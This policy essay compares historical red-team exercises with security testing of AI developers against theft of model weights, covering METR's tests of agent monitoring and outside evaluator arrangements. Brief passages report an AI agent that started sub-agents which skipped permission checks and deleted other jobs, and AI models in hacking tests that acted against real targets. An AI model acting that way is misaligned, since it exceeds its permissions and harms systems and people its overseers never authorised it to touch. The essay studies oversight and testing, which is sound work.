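Two tests that CISA made public in August 2026 show the value of reporting what happened before anyone helped the attackers. CISA tested a government organisation and a water utility at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing group.

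Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, reports that testers used deceptive emails to get into workstations at a government organisation and a water utility. At the government organisation, they read the security staff's email and saw that nobody was responding to alerts about the attack, which were lost among thousands of false alarms. The utility's staff isolated the three affected workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

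The utility's contacts then gave the testers the access they would have had if nobody had caught them. The testers reached sensitive business systems and a gateway near the plant's control systems, where the defenders detected and isolated them again.

In Starks's headline, the water sector passed. Paganini (2026) covers the same tests under the opposite headline, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. Both headlines are defensible, since the utility stopped the first attack but lost control of its domain after the restart. Readers can reconcile them because CISA reported the two stages separately. In Millennium Challenge, by contrast, the official ruling of four sunk ships replaced the first result.

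Reporting both stages takes only a few more sentences, though officials must be willing to publish an embarrassing result. This reporting doesn't correct any artificial conditions in the first stage, such as those that exposed the fleet in 2002.

The organisers can also log every later intervention. The Defense Science Board understood that Joint Forces Command would record when and why it constrained the red team in Millennium Challenge. Van Riper's report shows why such a log is useful, because readers can tell from its dated messages which of the blue team's successes came after control gave orders to the red team.

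Keeping a log requires at least one person in the control room who has no other job, since busy umpires will fall behind. The log also needs to include the rules the organisers set before play. If the scenario already forbids bribery, control never has to step in to stop it, so the log would otherwise miss that limit.

### Keeping trials apart from contests

Joint Forces Command's representatives told the board that red teams should challenge a concept before people stake large sums and their careers on it. The board reported that "concepts can fail; experiments fail only if nothing is learned". It judged Millennium Challenge "more demonstration than experiment", because the organisers had arranged events in a way that prevented free play.

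The command could have held an unscripted contest in simulation some weeks earlier and used the live troops only to demonstrate procedures. Hundreds of staff would have had to take part in a second event, adding to the cost of an already expensive exercise, but the red team could have won without disrupting the paratroopers' schedule.

There is less evidence for separating experiments from training and demonstrations than the popularity of this remedy suggests. Millennium Challenge mixed these purposes and went badly, but the army's combined training and experiments produced useful ideas. Separation matters most when someone wants to claim that a concept would beat an enemy. Even then, luck may decide a single free contest, and the sponsor can still present the later demonstration as proof.

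### Changing the testers

SILENTSHIELD is the best evidence for using new attackers. The agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways, and CISA found that a new team with new methods got past nearly all their detection rules. Even after the defenders identified one of CISA's tools and wrote rules to find more like it, they missed the other six tool families the team was using.

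Familiarity was probably not the only reason, since CISA's team also had more time than most and deliberately varied its methods. The case therefore cannot isolate the effect of changing the people, but it shows that a good record against a familiar red team can be falsely reassuring.

New testers need time to learn how a site works, and in a live test they may break something that an experienced team would have left alone. Changing teams also makes results harder to compare over time, but organisers can reduce this problem by having each new team repeat a few of the previous team's attacks before trying its own.

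A new team may also have the same blind spots as the old one if its members come from the same background. The missile defence agency avoided this cheaply by choosing young engineers without special knowledge of the subject. It had set up the programme because outside advisers feared that its experts were neglecting simple countermeasures.

### Who receives the report

Whoever is responsible for a defence has reasons to play down a bad result, so the report should also go to someone else. GAO's 2007 sting, for example, prompted the NRC to tighten its licensing quickly.

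Outside bodies can make failures harder to hide, but they often lack the power to fix them. GAO could not make the NRC require sellers to check licences, and the inspector general could not make the Department of Homeland Security answer his report on airport shoe screening. The submarine team had a better arrangement, because the official who received its reports could act on them.

Reporting results to outsiders can also make defenders less open with the red team. CISA deals with this by withholding the names of the organisations it tests, and it coordinated its SILENTSHIELD account with the agency it had tested. This probably makes organisations more willing to let CISA publish their mistakes, but without names, outsiders cannot check whether the organisations fixed the problems.

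CISA also rarely publishes reports on its red teams. The two organisations in the 2026 account volunteered for testing, so they may have been unusually confident or worried. If organisations with the worst results are less likely to agree to publication, the public accounts will make defences look stronger than they are, however carefully CISA runs each test.

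## What do these cases imply for security tests of AI developers?

Companies that build advanced AI need to know whether a thief could copy their models, and a foreign state is the hardest thief to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its protections are not meant to stop a state that specifically targets the company. Even a skilled and honest test against that standard would therefore not answer the most important question, which is whether such a state could steal the models.

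Government red teams tried to imitate state attackers, though with too little time and too few tools. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did narrower tests at Anthropic and OpenAI of how the companies monitor their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The government exercises are still a useful guide because AI developers are adopting several of the arrangements that made the results of those exercises misleading.

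### What a state would want to steal

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The filters that block dangerous requests are largely separate programs, so a thief could run the model without them.

A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the example of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that have identical weights. Fable 5 is public and has broader filters, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

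In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for its industry that put the unauthorised removal of weights first in the definition of a critical safety incident. The company also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as developers check their customers more closely and make it harder to copy a model by training on its answers.

A state that wants one particular model can keep trying for years, recruit an employee, or use software flaws that nobody else knows about, whereas a criminal gang may give up and look for an easier victim.

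### RAND's levels and what followed them

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes Level 1 as enough to stop amateurs. Level 3 is aimed at more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state.

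The levels are useful to testers because each one specifies a type of attacker. Without a level, "the company passed a security test" could mean that it kept out a teenager, which the Pentagon failed to do in 1998, or a foreign intelligence service.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the top level, Level 5, as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. The first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the standard, wants Level 5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. It aims to let developers activate this level of security within six months of deciding to, but the standard does not commit them to doing so.

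More than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, are working on the project, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The companies' involvement should make the controls practical, but it also gives them a say in how strict a standard they may have to meet.

A rival wants more than a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the methods and know-how behind a model, with 44 kinds of attack and another five levels. An employee can give away some of these insights in a short conversation, even if the company has locked away the weights. A red team that fails to reach the weights has therefore tested only part of what a state might take.

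### What Anthropic has disclosed

In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, partly to keep its weights from thieves. The standard, called ASL-3, aims to protect weights well against most attackers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists three groups that the standard leaves out:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
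- about ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new kinds of attack
- insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

The company wrote that defending against states and such insiders requires security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". According to the commentary on the August report, the exclusion was still in place that month, and Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet stop such attackers.

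ASL-3 works rather like the NRC's design basis threat for nuclear plants. It is reasonable to limit which attackers a standard covers, because no company can defend against everything. The Pentagon's test office treats the gap between its red teams and foreign states as a fault in the tests. At Anthropic, the gap is in the standard itself, so a better red team would not close it.

The February report also lists ten controls on the weights. One requires a second employee to approve access, and another limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The appendix gives each control's purpose but no results from attempts to defeat it. The lack of results does not mean that the controls failed or went untested.

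In August the company removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six. Publishing a list of weak points would help thieves, but readers cannot tell whether the missing caveats are minor or serious.

The tests that Anthropic and METR have described in 2026 give little direct evidence about theft.

| What the testers examined | Who did it | Result | What it shows about theft of weights |
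|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents | One METR employee, for three weeks in February and March | Several new vulnerabilities, some since fixed | Indirect evidence about spotting insiders, human or AI |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, for three weeks | A number of new vulnerabilities | The same |
| Anthropic's filters against requests about biological weapons | Anthropic's automated red team, compared with outside bounty hunters | Matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons | None, because a thief could run the model without the filters |
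| A prototype of Anthropic's work on isolated networks | Anthropic | A working prototype and a list of the controls it would need | What isolation might cost, but not whether it would keep a state out |

METR announced the OpenAI result in October. In both monitoring tests, one or two testers succeeded within three weeks. As in Eligible Receiver, success by such a small team is more worrying than success by a large one, unless the company gave the testers more help than a real intruder would get.

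The filter test has some good features. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company announced in February what would count as success, months before it had a result. Hundreds of outsiders had taken part in its bounty programme, which gave it something to compare its own system with. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the system and judged the outcome. The 24 comparisons are also not independent, because they used the same eight questions against three versions of the filters. Nor does the result show that the method can help the company stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, as it hoped, because the comparison was with bounty hunters.

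The network prototype is more relevant to theft. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built the prototype and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. The work had mostly measured how much isolation would slow staff down and did not focus on matching physical security.

### Limits that carry over

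Three weeks is slightly longer than the Pentagon's red teams usually get in an exercise, but much shorter than the five-month attack in CISA's SILENTSHIELD test. A developer that held out for three weeks would have shown little about how it would fare against an opponent who could stay for a year.

Tests may also leave out suppliers, as the Pentagon's did with its cloud vendors, even though people can reach an AI developer's models through its suppliers. In April 2026, according to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They did not get the weights or any customer data.

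Anthropic quickly shut off the access, within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that figure excludes any time before the company found out. A report that gave only the response time would have made the defence look better than it was. A test confined to Anthropic's own network would probably have missed the route.

Insiders are harder to imitate, because testers aren't allowed to coerce an engineer. A company can partly get around this by giving the red team an ordinary employee's account and seeing how far into its systems the team can get, similar to the "leg-up" in European bank tests. This test would not show how easily a state could recruit the employee.

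Accidents can test defences against insiders too. The same commentary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging his use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff learned about the agents from the damage, much as the guards at Y-12 learned about the activists when the activists walked up to a patrol car.

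Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents. Even so, the accident is better evidence about unmonitored work than a test in which everyone knows the agents are being watched.

Control staff also have to keep a test from doing harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several AI models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, the models acted against real targets. The institute was testing the models' ability to attack rather than a company's defences, but Anthropic already uses its models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, so tests of developers could carry similar risks.

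After this and earlier incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules under which it resumed them. Under these rules, testers should normally cut off internet access, tell the model what is out of bounds, and use a monitor that ends any run in which the model goes out of bounds.

These are sensible precautions, like the 1997 ban on switching off real electricity. They also mean that the company whose models were being tested wrote the rules and could suspend the testing. If a monitor stops a run, the testers should report that the model tried to leave its limits, because counting the run as harmless would give false reassurance.

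### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI developer's systems change much faster than a nuclear plant's. The plant's fences and pump rooms will be in roughly the same places when the NRC returns three years later. The METR employee finished testing Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026. In early April, the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and began a company-wide effort to strengthen them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

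By the summer, then, the company had changed so much that a test from the spring no longer described it. Some of the holes the test found may have closed, while new computers and new uses of AI agents may have opened others. An annual test therefore suits an AI developer less well than it suits a plant. The Pentagon's persistent operations are a better model.

Stolen weights also can't be recovered, even if the thief is later found and punished. After GAO's sting in Texas, the NRC could revoke the licence and have the orders cancelled, but a thief who copies a file keeps the copy. The owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there.

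A red team should therefore measure whether the defenders would have reacted before the copy was complete. Here the sheer size of the weights helps them. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is meant to make moving a file of several terabytes slow and easier to notice. If the file has size S and can leave at no more than r bytes per second, copying takes at least

t = S ÷ r

Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes per second. Copying would take about 56 hours, so defenders who noticed within a day could stop it before half the file had left, but a week would be too late. This holds only if the limit covers every route out, so testers would have to check that there are no others. They can do all this with a worthless file of the same size.

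Finally, private testers lack the powers of a state. CISA can test a civilian federal agency without its permission, but METR needs an invitation from the developer. A private tester who broke into a supplier without consent could be committing a crime. Private testers also don't normally see secret intelligence about how foreign services work, and even the Pentagon's testers cannot use it in full.

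A government red team could fill part of this gap. CISA already tests organisations that volunteer, and an AI developer could ask to be tested too. But the developer might not want to show a government its most valuable property, and CISA may have fewer testers to send after the recent cuts.

### Who sets the terms and who publishes

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its law, SB 315, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley (2026). From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

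Illinois requires the audit but lets the developer pick the auditor. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If the auditor checks a company against a framework that leaves out state attackers, the company could comply fully and still be vulnerable to them. A compliance audit can also miss failures in daily work, as the NRC's review of the Texas licensing programme did.

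Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to need an audit. The fine for later violations is up to $3 million. The fines alone may not deter a large developer, though a public finding against it might. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, so the audit requirement could also be challenged before 2028.

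CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump used the White House accord of September 2026 to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. It was unclear in October who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and who they would report to. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory that dislikes an evaluator's findings can end the arrangement.

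Anthropic has gone further on its own. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. METR may also say publicly that it removed something and whether it agreed with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

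These are better publication terms than Van Riper had after Millennium Challenge. METR has also shown it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was little evidence of the overall level of risk.

But top-tier access is the exception. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. If Anthropic withheld bad results, the published ones would make the company look safer than it is.

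Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the pair have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has a conflict of interest like Wackenhut's at the nuclear plants, so a favourable report from it will be harder to trust, even if the work is honest.

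OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, and said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. That month it fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, as the inspector general did at Y-12. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with METR.

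Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of its risk reports. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers since April 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (TheZvi, 2026) points out that the trust had not requested one for the August report. METR did review two sections of that report, but neither was about the security of the model weights.

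GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an outside review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic itself judges the report to be significantly redacted. The company therefore helps decide when outsiders must check what it left out. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to protect their independence.

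### Why limited tests are still worth requiring

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but readers then wrongly assume that everything else is fine. He would still rather have six evaluators than none.

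Krell is right on both points, as a fault at Anthropic shows. From May 2025 to April 2026, the companies that supply people to rate Claude's answers used Claude without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. The fault affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nobody noticed for eleven months. When Anthropic later reviewed the exchanges it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

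A tester with one of those accounts could probably have found the fault in an afternoon, without a state's money or secret intelligence, by sending a request that the filters should have blocked. This fault concerned misuse, but controls on the weights can also fail unnoticed, and simple tests can catch some of those failures.

The risk is that a company or politician will then treat the test as proof of security against foreign states. An attestation like the one for European bank tests would reduce that risk if it also named the attackers the test left out.
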